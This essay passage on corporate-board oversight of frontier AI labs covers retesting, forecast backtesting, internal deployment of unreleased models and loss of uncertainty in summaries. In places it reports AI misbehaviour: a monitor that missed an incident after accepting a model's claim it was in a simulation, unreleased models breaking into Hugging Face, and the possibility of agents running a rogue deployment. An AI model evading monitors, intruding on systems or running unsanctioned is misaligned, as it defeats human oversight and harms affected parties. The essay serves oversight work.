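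Incident reports also leave out whatever the monitors miss. Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, having them read the model's reasoning after the fact. They missed the incident involving the malicious package because the monitor also treated the model's argument that it was in a simulation as true.

Retesting measures gains that have not yet caused an incident. The company retests a model it released earlier, using the best prompts, tools and budget now available, and compares the new result with the old one. The difference helps the company set the margin for its next model. Repeating the old test, even every quarter, usually can't measure this difference because that test uses the old tools.

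Goemans and colleagues suggest that it is more practical for a company to estimate what a person or group with given resources could get out of a model in a given time than to find the model's absolute limit, which becomes harder as people outside the company improve its performance. A board might want one estimate for a lone amateur with a month and a small budget, and another for a criminal group with a year. Retesting takes skilled people away from new models, so it makes sense to focus on models that are still widely used and that came close to a threshold.

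A retest has little effect if the board treats the original decision as finished. When directors approve a release, they can record what would bring the decision back to them. In the invented case of the cyberattack model, release without safeguards made sense only if the test's detection rate was above about 88%. The minutes could state that figure, and evidence that the rate was lower would put the release back on the agenda. Other conditions might be:

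- a retest that raises the score by more than the margin the board had allowed
- a published method that makes the model much better at a dangerous task
- the discovery that a safeguard the board relied on was not running for some users
- a serious failure at another company that management can't rule out at its own within two weeks

The third condition would have applied to the contractor filters. Anthropic corrected its February rating, but a correction does not by itself reopen the decisions people made while they believed the old rating. Written conditions reopen those decisions automatically, so no director has to accuse anyone of a mistake. The board should set only a few conditions, because if it reopens a release every month, it will soon start approving releases without careful review.

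### Learning from a record of forecasts

Finally, a board can have someone log what the evaluation team predicted and what people later found. Banks have done this for decades under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 1996 rules for checking banks' own models of market risk.

Each day, the bank calculates its value-at-risk, a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If the figure is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, the day counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions. Supervisors compare the bank's figures with its actual results, which is called backtesting, and sort the bank into one of three zones. The table shows how often a bank would land in each zone by chance, first with an accurate model and then with one that sets the figure too low, so that losses exceed it on 2% of days instead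 of 1%.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Accurate model | Model that is wrong twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | under 0.1% | 3% |

In the green zone, supervisors normally do nothing. In the yellow zone, the bank usually has to hold more capital, and the amount rises with the number of exceptions. In the red zone, supervisors presume that the model is faulty. Under the 1996 rules, a bank had to hold at least three times its average value-at-risk, and a bad record could raise the multiple to four. Banks knew the consequences in advance, so they could not argue after a bad year that five exceptions were acceptable.

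An AI developer could adapt this by asking its evaluation team for forecasts that can be proven wrong. For example, the team might say it is 90% confident that nobody will raise a model's score on a set of cyber tasks by more than 15 points within six months. Someone outside the team would check the result after six months. If too many forecasts failed, the company would widen its safety margins by an amount the board had set in advance.

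The main difficulty is the small number of forecasts. Even with the 250 results a bank gets each year, the table shows that a model that is wrong twice as often as claimed has a 44% chance of ending in the green zone. Suppose an AI company makes 12 forecasts a year at 90% confidence, and the board treats four failures as a warning. An accurate team would trigger the warning in fewer than 3% of years, but a team whose forecasts hold only 70% of the time would avoid it in almost half. The forecasts may also fail together, because one new tool could raise several models' scores at once. The board would then have less independent evidence than 12 results suggest.

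A bank learns its profit or loss to the dollar every evening, but an AI company has to retest its model to learn whether a forecast of the model's capabilities was right. Until it does, the company should record the forecast's accuracy as unknown.

Banks also have a stronger incentive than evaluation teams to forecast accurately, because a bank that overstates its value-at-risk to avoid exceptions has to hold more capital, which costs money. An evaluation team could avoid failed forecasts by making vague or very cautious ones. The board could prevent this by tying forecasts to safeguards, so that a team that expects a gain of up to 40 points has to recommend the protection that a gain of that size would require.

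Backtesting counts each loss over the limit as one exception, whether it is slightly over or ruinous. For an AI developer, a single failed forecast might mean that a released model can help someone make a weapon, so the company should tell its directors about every serious forecasting error when it happens, regardless of how many there have been that year.

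## Models used inside the company before the board hears of them

A board can follow every released model closely and still know little about the company's strongest model. Employees use new models before customers do, and some are never released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected this internal use to become more common for commercial reasons. An AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers are its researchers, so it gains most from its best model by using it for AI research. It may also gain by keeping that model away from competitors.

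More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They also said that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies do that, a board that reviews models only at release will never review the most capable ones.

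### What an internal model can reach

The same model can be riskier inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and give work to other AI systems. A customer's chatbot can do none of this on the company's servers. Directors who see only a capability score therefore need to know what the model can access.

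A model used only inside a company can still have effects outside it. Mills notes that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring, but METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

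### Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes two unreleased models and calls the stronger one Model 2. The company had no plans to release it, but staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The report came out on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, so Model 2 had existed for at least 30 days before the public learned of it.

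Anthropic measured Model 2 in two ways that give quite different impressions. Its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. CoBench tests how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers. It consists of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development, according to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The index scores below come from *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) by 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, and the CoBench scores come from Zvi.

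| Model | Composite index | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.8 | 62.8% |

A director shown only the index would naturally conclude that not much had happened. The lead was 1.5 points, smaller than the previous step and with a wide margin of error. Zvi equates it to about a month of ordinary progress.

Model 2 scores 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench. According to 吕, Anthropic estimates that a system able to completely replace its technical staff would score at least 85%, though 新智元 describes the 85% as the success rate of Anthropic's own researchers. Mythos 5 was about 35 points short of 85% and Model 2 about 22, so the new model closed more than a third of the gap.

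Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 is unlikely to be chance, given the size of the test. If each model had one attempt at each problem, two equally good models would differ by less than about 6.5 points in 95% of comparisons, and Model 2's lead is nearly twice that. Mythos 5 trails Mythos Preview by 4.5 points, which could easily be chance.

Because the index averages results across fields, the director would miss that the model had improved most at the work that produces the next model. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses a capability threshold if it could substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and CoBench bears directly on that threshold. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others. Zvi guesses that Anthropic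 did not bother to give Model 2 a full range of general skills, given its purpose. If that guess is right, a composite index will tend to underrate models that a company builds for its own use.

CoBench alone could mislead a director too. It would suggest that Mythos 5 was a step backwards, and a score of 62.8% doesn't mean that the model can do 62.8% of a researcher's job. Anthropic wrote that its models had not replaced its research staff, particularly the more senior ones. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A board paper would need both numbers, with a sentence on what each measures.

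### How old the board's information is

Anthropic published its August report 30 days after the coverage date, the longest gap its policy allows. A report may mention later events, but Anthropic does not guarantee that this information is complete. The company released Claude Opus 5, for example, after the August report's coverage date.

The policy also limits which internal models a report has to cover to those that Anthropic has judged to pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. These include, at least, any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If staff start using such a model the day after the coverage date, they may use it for months before the next report, which has to explain how the company decided to use it and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

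The cost of this delay depends on how fast models improve. Take a company whose reports close 30 days before they reach the directors and arrive every 90 days. On the day a report arrives, its information is 30 days old. Just before the next one arrives, it is 120 days old. If the time horizon of the company's best model doubles every D days, then over that period it has grown by a factor of:

growth = 2^(age of the information / D)

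With a doubling time of 105 days, the time horizon of the best model in use is 2^(30/105), or about 1.2, times the reported figure when the directors first read the report, and 2^(120/105), or about 2.2, times that figure just before the next report replaces it. If the report gives 20 hours, the best model is at about 24 hours at first and about 44 hours by the end.

The table shows how much the result depends on the doubling time. The last column is for a company that publishes only every six months, the longest interval that Anthropic's policy allows.

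| Doubling time | 30 days old | 120 days old | 210 days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 105 days | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 60 days | 1.4 | 4.0 | 11.3 |

This calculation assumes that the report was accurate on its coverage date and that directors hear nothing in between. It also assumes they receive the report on the day it is published, although Anthropic's managers may share a report with the board earlier. The figure of 105 days is another assumption, and the true figure is hard to establish now that many of the tests are too easy for the best models. That figure may be shrinking if AI is speeding up research, which is the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Doubling a model's time horizon also doesn't make it twice as dangerous.

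Smooth growth is the least realistic assumption, because a company's best model improves in steps. An old report stays correct until staff switch to a stronger model. If a company adopts a stronger internal model every 90 days on average, at unpredictable times, the chance that a report still covers the company's best model is about 72% on the day it arrives and 26% on the last day before the next report replaces it.

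Waiting for an outside opinion adds to the lag. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared 97 days after the coverage date, and METR's review of the section on automated research appeared 113 days after it. At a doubling time of 105 days, the frontier would have grown by factors of 1.9 and 2.1 in those periods.

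A company can shorten the lag more by reporting more often than by writing each report faster. Cutting the writing time from 30 days to 15 lowers the worst case from a factor of 2.2 to 2.0. Reporting every 30 days, with the writing time unchanged, lowers it to 1.5. But 186 pages a month would be a lot for the authors to write and the directors to read, so most proposals rely on shorter documents or on something other than a fixed schedule.

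### Ways to tell the board sooner

| Remedy | What starts it | When the board hears | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before internal use | Staff want to start using a stronger model | Before use begins | Delay to research, including safety research |
| Notice of a set event | A test score, a new kind of access, an incident | Within days | Someone has to define the events and watch for them |
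| Standing access to internal results | A director or adviser decides to look | When they look | Skilled readers, and a greater risk of leaks |
| Forecast of the next model | A planned training run, or a fixed date | Before the model exists | Staff time, and the forecast may be wrong |
| Copy of the SB 53 summary | The calendar, normally every three months | Up to three months later, plus the time to write it | Very little, because the company has to write it anyway |

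**Review before internal use.** Stix and colleagues want companies to test a model for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, before staff start using it. They also propose an internal version of the document that companies publish with a new model, a body to supervise decisions about internal use, and a technical team to enforce the rules. Anthropic already has some kind of review process, which its August risk report covers in a separate section.

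It is hard to say when internal use begins. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model needs no release date or stable version, so the company can keep training it and connecting it to other systems without ever declaring it finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, running evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it as well. Model 2 and Mythos 5 would both count under this definition, but an experimental version that nobody puts to work would not.

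If a company adopts six stronger models a year and each review takes a week, its researchers, including some who work on safety, lose about six weeks' use of the best available model. The company can reduce the loss by letting a small, closely monitored group use the model during the review, which may also reveal things the tests missed, as OpenAI found with its model for long tasks. Directors could approve a rule, for example that no model may change training code until its review is complete, and hear about every exception without having to carry out the review themselves.

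Anthropic promises the public an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model is much riskier. If staff take two months to make that determination, they have missed no deadline. Anthropic also promises to notify the board promptly when it has substantiated a report that someone broke the policy and a material safety risk is involved. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gets regular briefings on model training and capability evaluations, but the policy's governance commitments include no such briefings for the board.

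A better trigger would be something nobody has to interpret, such as the first day more than 50 employees use a model, or a score well above the best one in the last report. A rule that directors must be told of any two-point rise on the composite index would have missed Model 2. A rule based on a 10-point rise on CoBench would have caught it if the company measured from Mythos 5, but not if it measured from Mythos Preview, which scored higher. The board should choose the test and the baseline before anyone knows the results.

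A few regularly reported numbers about how the company uses its models may be more useful to a director than going through every internal result. Charnock and colleagues list measures for regulators and the public that would also suit a board. They include the share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models, how long agents typically run without a person steering them, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. A director with no technical training can see that something has changed if agents worked alone for minutes in the spring and for days in the autumn.

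In METR's exercise, the four companies shared their strongest models and private information during a fixed period, whether or not they were about to release anything, though each could withdraw quietly. This suggests that such access is practical, and an adviser to the board could receive the same material. Leaks are a reasonable concern, since outside directors often have other jobs and the results would interest competitors, but boards already handle secrets such as unannounced mergers.

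**Forecasts.** The August report assesses the risks from present models, and Zvi would have liked it to project future risks as well. The evaluation team could add a page on the model it expects staff to be using when the next report arrives. Under the assumptions above, that model's time horizon would be about 2.2 times the one in the current report. Anthropic already uses forecasts in its threshold for automated research, which covers a doubling of the rate of progress whether the company has observed it or only expects it.

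Of these remedies, only a forecast gives a board time to order safeguards before the model exists. But it will fail in the cases that matter most, when a model is better at something than anyone expected. Someone who followed only the index would have forecast Model 2 quite accurately but missed its gain on research problems.

SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of risk from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The text quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* requires a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. Developers submit these summaries confidentially, according to CounselStack's copy of the law.

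Kwon and Casper find several gaps in the law. The state gets a summary but not the underlying test data, and the law provides no independent way to verify the summary. The law also doesn't define which changes to a model require an update between reports, so staff could switch to a much stronger model the day after a summary goes out and the state might hear nothing for three months. New York's RAISE Act has similar gaps. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it is still unsettled whether Europe's AI Act applies to internal deployment.

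The summary is still worth sharing with directors because sending them a copy takes almost no effort. A board that hasn't asked for one may know less about its own company's internal models than a state emergency office does. The company could also report to the board on the schedule Charnock and colleagues suggest for benchmark scores, at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Reporting at each major update would catch sudden jumps, and the 90-day limit would catch a series of small changes that nobody considered major. Charnock and colleagues admit that the most complex tests are difficult to run reliably and need a lot of computing power.

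### Too many notices

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and never intends to release. If directors were notified about all of them, they would soon stop reading the notices. They might also start managing the company. A director who has approved the internal use of a particular model is poorly placed to criticise that decision later, and staff who need the board's consent for routine research will wait for it or find a way around it. A company's lawyers may also prefer fewer notices, because each one is a warning that directors could be accused of ignoring.

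This is a strong argument against asking the board to approve every internal model, but a weaker one against sending it notices, because the company can control how many it sends. Consider a hypothetical company that runs 20 internal models a year on five tests, each the size of CoBench, and notifies a committee of the board whenever a model beats the previous best by a set margin. The table shows how many false alarms a year this rule would produce if none of the models were really better, and its chance of catching a true gain of 8 points on one test.

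| Margin | Attempts at each problem | False notices a year | Chance of catching an 8-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | about 7 | 82% |
| 10 points | 1 | about 0.1 | 27% |
| 5 points | 4 | about 0.1 | 96% |

Raising the margin spares the directors false alarms but misses most gains of this size. Running each problem four times avoids both problems but takes four times as much computing. The calculation assumes that all the attempts are independent and that scores are close to 50%. A company that complains about overloading its directors could therefore spend more on testing before it cuts back on notices.

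The committee can receive the notices on behalf of the full board, and management need not ask for a decision each time. A half-page notice could cover what the new model does better, which systems it can reach, who is using it and what management has decided. A director who isn't satisfied can ask for a meeting.

METR agreed that the risk from Model 2 was low, so a director who heard about the model a month late probably lost little. The models that broke into Hugging Face are a stronger case for telling directors promptly. They were also unreleased, so a review scheduled for their release would have come after the attack.

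## How findings change on their way to the board

A half-page notice reaches directors sooner than a 186-page report, but someone has to decide what to leave out. Most cuts are harmless. However, ranges and test conditions are often among the first details cut, and directors need them to judge how far to trust a result.

### What a summary removes

Suppose a company's threshold is a score of 60 on a test of some dangerous ability. The evaluation team puts one model's score at 50, with a standard error of 6 points, and another's at 57, with a standard error of 10. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the first model's true score has about a 5% chance of being above 60, and the second's about 38%. In a board paper, both would probably appear as "below threshold".

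The problem gets worse when a paper covers several risks. If it lists five abilities as "below threshold" and each independently has a 20% chance of being above it, the chance that at least one is above is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Few directors reading the list would guess that at least one entry is probably wrong.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, though clearly written to be candid, shows on a small scale how a summary can leave out uncertainty. A table near the front rates the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A sentence under the table describes all four risks as low. That is fair, and for three of them it errs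 on the side of caution. But it omits the substantial uncertainty about the fourth, and someone drafting a one-page board paper would be more likely to copy the sentence than the table.

A rating also doesn't show why someone chose it. In August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Zvi, the separate claims in Anthropic's argument still pointed to a very low risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Directors might ask for more safeguards if the risk has risen and more testing if the estimate has become less certain, but they can't tell from the rating which has happened.

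Zvi also complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection in the report without changing its conclusion. Such caveats are the easiest to cut, because the conclusion looks the same without them.

### Who writes the summary

The people who summarise a finding often have something to gain or lose from it. An executive with a launch date would like the model to be below the threshold. A safety team that wants a bigger budget has some reason to make the danger look larger, and a company raising money may want to impress investors with how fast its research is going. Any of them can skew a summary without lying, by treating the doubts that suit them as essential and the rest as technical detail.

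After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote in an appendix to the official report that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ran from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one, but it lost two in the 135 missions it eventually flew.

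Feynman thought that managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure, in which case they can hardly have been talking to their own engineers. The managers don't seem to have reached their figure by rounding the engineers' 1 in 100, so the two estimates show how far beliefs can diverge within an organisation rather than how a summary goes wrong. A closer parallel is the evening before the launch, when engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold and their own managers overruled them. The official commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' advice.

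At JPMorgan Chase, a change of model halved the measured risk of the same trades. In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office was over its limit for value-at-risk. At the end of the month the bank approved a new model, which the office itself had developed, and the office's value-at-risk for 27 January fell from $132 million to $66 million. The office later lost at least $6.2 billion, according to the US Senate subcommittee that investigated. The bank's own inquiry found that staff had copied figures between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula understated the risk because it divided by a sum instead of an average.

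A committee of JPMorgan's directors also reviewed the losses and concluded in January 2013 that managers had not told the board's risk committee about the portfolio's serious problems in time for it to deal with them. A director who saw only the value-at-risk figures for January 2012 would have thought that the office had halved its risk. Showing the old and new models' results side by side for a few months would have prevented that mistake.

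AI companies change their methods too. Anthropic lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes between its February and August reports. Zvi finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. A director who reads "not crossed" in both reports should know that the threshold changed between them.

### A staff survey with a missing answer

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its own research are unusually well documented, so readers can trace one finding through several texts. Such a speedup matters for safety because it leaves less time to test each model and prepare for the next.

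In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the model. In May, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this argument.

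METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk. It wanted a bigger sample, different framing and more finely graded answer options, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a negative one.

A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 19 say no and one leaves the question blank. If the company counts the blank as a no, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of all staff who would say yes is about 14%. Had that person said yes, the bound would be about 22%. Neither figure is alarming, but "nobody thought so" suggests much more certainty than the survey can support. The employees may also be wrong.

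METR also had a more basic objection, that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal long before it replaced the researchers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on additional evidence that had come in since the release of Opus 4.6. This included METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that it had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. A board paper could therefore truthfully state that an outside evaluator agreed with the company, and leave out that the evaluator thought the company hadn't given enough evidence for its conclusion.

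METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published two reviews, one covering the version it first received and one taking the planned changes into account. It recommends the first to readers. Directors could also ask to see both the draft that went to the reviewers and the final version, because the corrections show where the original reasoning was weak.

### What "faster" measures

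Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them personally can be much higher than anyone's estimate for the company. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* challenged a self-reported figure of four times. Its author guessed, with low confidence, that AI made the staff's work about 1.55 times as fast, and thought that well-informed employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that by October the average answer in informal polls at Anthropic was about 12 times, for work with the strongest internal model. Staff had voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

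There are good reasons to discount such answers. METR (2026) points out that people in its early 2025 study overestimated how much time AI saved them on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, someone who thought AI had cut the time for a job by 30% would really have taken 10% longer. In a later survey, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier result.

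However, even accurate figures for individual work would be far higher than the figure for the company's overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic project.) Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If each accounts for half of the progress and the growth in training stays at its old pace, then doubling overall progress requires methods to improve three times as fast:

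0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and computing for experiments count equally:

rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing)

Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast as before, which would require researchers to do four to nine times as much work with the same computing power. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates perhaps ten times as much work today, though with a lot of uncertainty.

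So staff could be right that AI makes them about 12 times as productive while the models improve only twice as fast. Two employees could then honestly give the board different figures for how much AI speeds up the company's research, with one writing 12 for staff productivity and the other writing 2 for the rate at which the models improve. The poll and Cotra's figure agree, but both are too rough for that to confirm either.

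Employees also disagree about what caused the speed-up. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of two is the company's threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR read a private version of the report, which Brinsa compares with the public one. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that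 one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public sentence is defensible. If the best estimate is just under two and the true figure is more likely to be lower than higher, "not yet" was more likely to be right than wrong. But if Anthropic would have put the chance that the figure exceeded two at 40%, the sentence had a 40% chance of being wrong, and readers of the public version could not have known that.

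If a board is told only which side of a threshold a model is more likely to be on, it also can't act on a risk unless the probability is above 50%. Few boards would knowingly set the bar that high for a serious risk. In the invented case of the cyberattack model, the bar was 5%.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure a research speed-up that precisely. METR thought the July models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold.

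The documented difference is between a private and a public text, so it does not show that anyone misinformed Anthropic's directors. If managers shared the underlying report with the board, as company policy requires, the directors should have had the fuller wording. No public record shows which version the directors received, or whether they also got a shorter paper and read only that.

Directors can easily check for this kind of change by asking for the private and public texts with every difference marked. They need no technical training to notice that a sentence containing "plausible" has disappeared. Some cuts will have a good explanation, such as protecting a trade secret, but it is hard to see how the words "it seems plausible" could reveal one on their own.

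### METR's estimate and how others retold it

METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measurements behind this. METR used Anthropic's composite index, on which Model 2 had only a small lead over Mythos 5. It estimated that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally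 well.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. It said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current increase, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic did not allow it to publish, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

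Anthropic broadly accepted the result. Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, said, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". His statement is less precise than the public wording in August, but it better reflects what the company knew.

Within days, the Associated Press, Cotra and Zvi Mowshowitz had all summarised METR's estimate. The Associated Press wrote a news report, which Scripps News carried as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Cotra published an essay, as did Mowshowitz (2026), whose essay was titled *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). The table shows how each first stated the finding.

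| Account | Earlier period for comparison | Uncertainty | What is improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | Ability on well-specified tasks |
| Scripps News | A year ago | None given | AI systems |
| Cotra | The previous twelve months | Mentioned further on | Capabilities |
| Mowshowitz | March 2024 to October 2025 | Confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 | Capabilities |

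All three left out that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to grade. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to less clearly defined work, which includes a good deal of research. Mowshowitz also turned a statement about what would not surprise METR into a confidence interval, which sounds like the result of a calculation. The interval METR calculated, from 1.5 to 2.8, is for the index.

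These changes are small, and Cotra and Mowshowitz know the subject well and linked to the original. An employee who condenses a finding for the board has less space and may have a stake in the answer. But lack of space is only a partial excuse, because *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) includes the range from 1.1 to 2.9, the figure of 1.4 and the doubt about real-world tasks, and it takes two minutes to read.

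Anthropic's other published figures could also have confused a director. According to Mowshowitz, the company put the speed-up at "at least" 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document it published with that model in September. The system card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and adding more recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. These figures don't show that research was slowing down, because 1.5 was a minimum and the estimates did not all cover the same models. But a director who remembered "not yet by a factor of 2" from August and then read "1.5" in September might have thought it was.

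### A threshold met on expectation

According to Cotra's summary, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for its threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. This is reasonable, but METR's figures leave room for doubt. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that time. If its fastest earlier pace was 20% above the average, the index figure of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. If only 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI alone accounts for an acceleration of about 1.7. Whether Anthropic had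 passed two therefore depended on the choice of baseline and on how much of the increase was attributed to AI. A director told only "above" or "below" would not see those choices.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. The company said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

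That explanation makes the August wording look less complete. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes the present, but the policy also covers what the company expects. In August Anthropic's central estimate was already just under two, and Axios reported that the company was seeing signs of acceleration. If Anthropic expected the pace to keep rising, its November reasoning might have led to the same answer in August. But in August it thought its estimate was probably too high, and by November it had newer models and METR's assessment to go on, so it may have changed its mind as the evidence grew.

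A board paper that recorded only "threshold met" would leave out whether the company had observed AI doubling the pace of research or only expected it to. If the doubling has already happened, safeguards and test schedules planned for the old pace are late. If it is only a forecast, the directors may still have a few months to prepare, and they can ask which results would show that the forecast was wrong.

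## Explaining uncertain results to directors who are not technical

A board paper can include every doubt the evaluation team had and still mislead the directors, because people interpret the same words about probability very differently. Directors with technical training can check the words against the test results, but most other directors cannot.

### What "unlikely" means to a reader

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states was "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who shared responsibility for the estimate, what odds they had meant. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their figures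 ranged from 20% to 80%.

They had worked over the text together and thought they agreed. The same could easily happen on a board, where one director might take "a serious possibility" as a reason to stop a release and another as a routine warning. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms.

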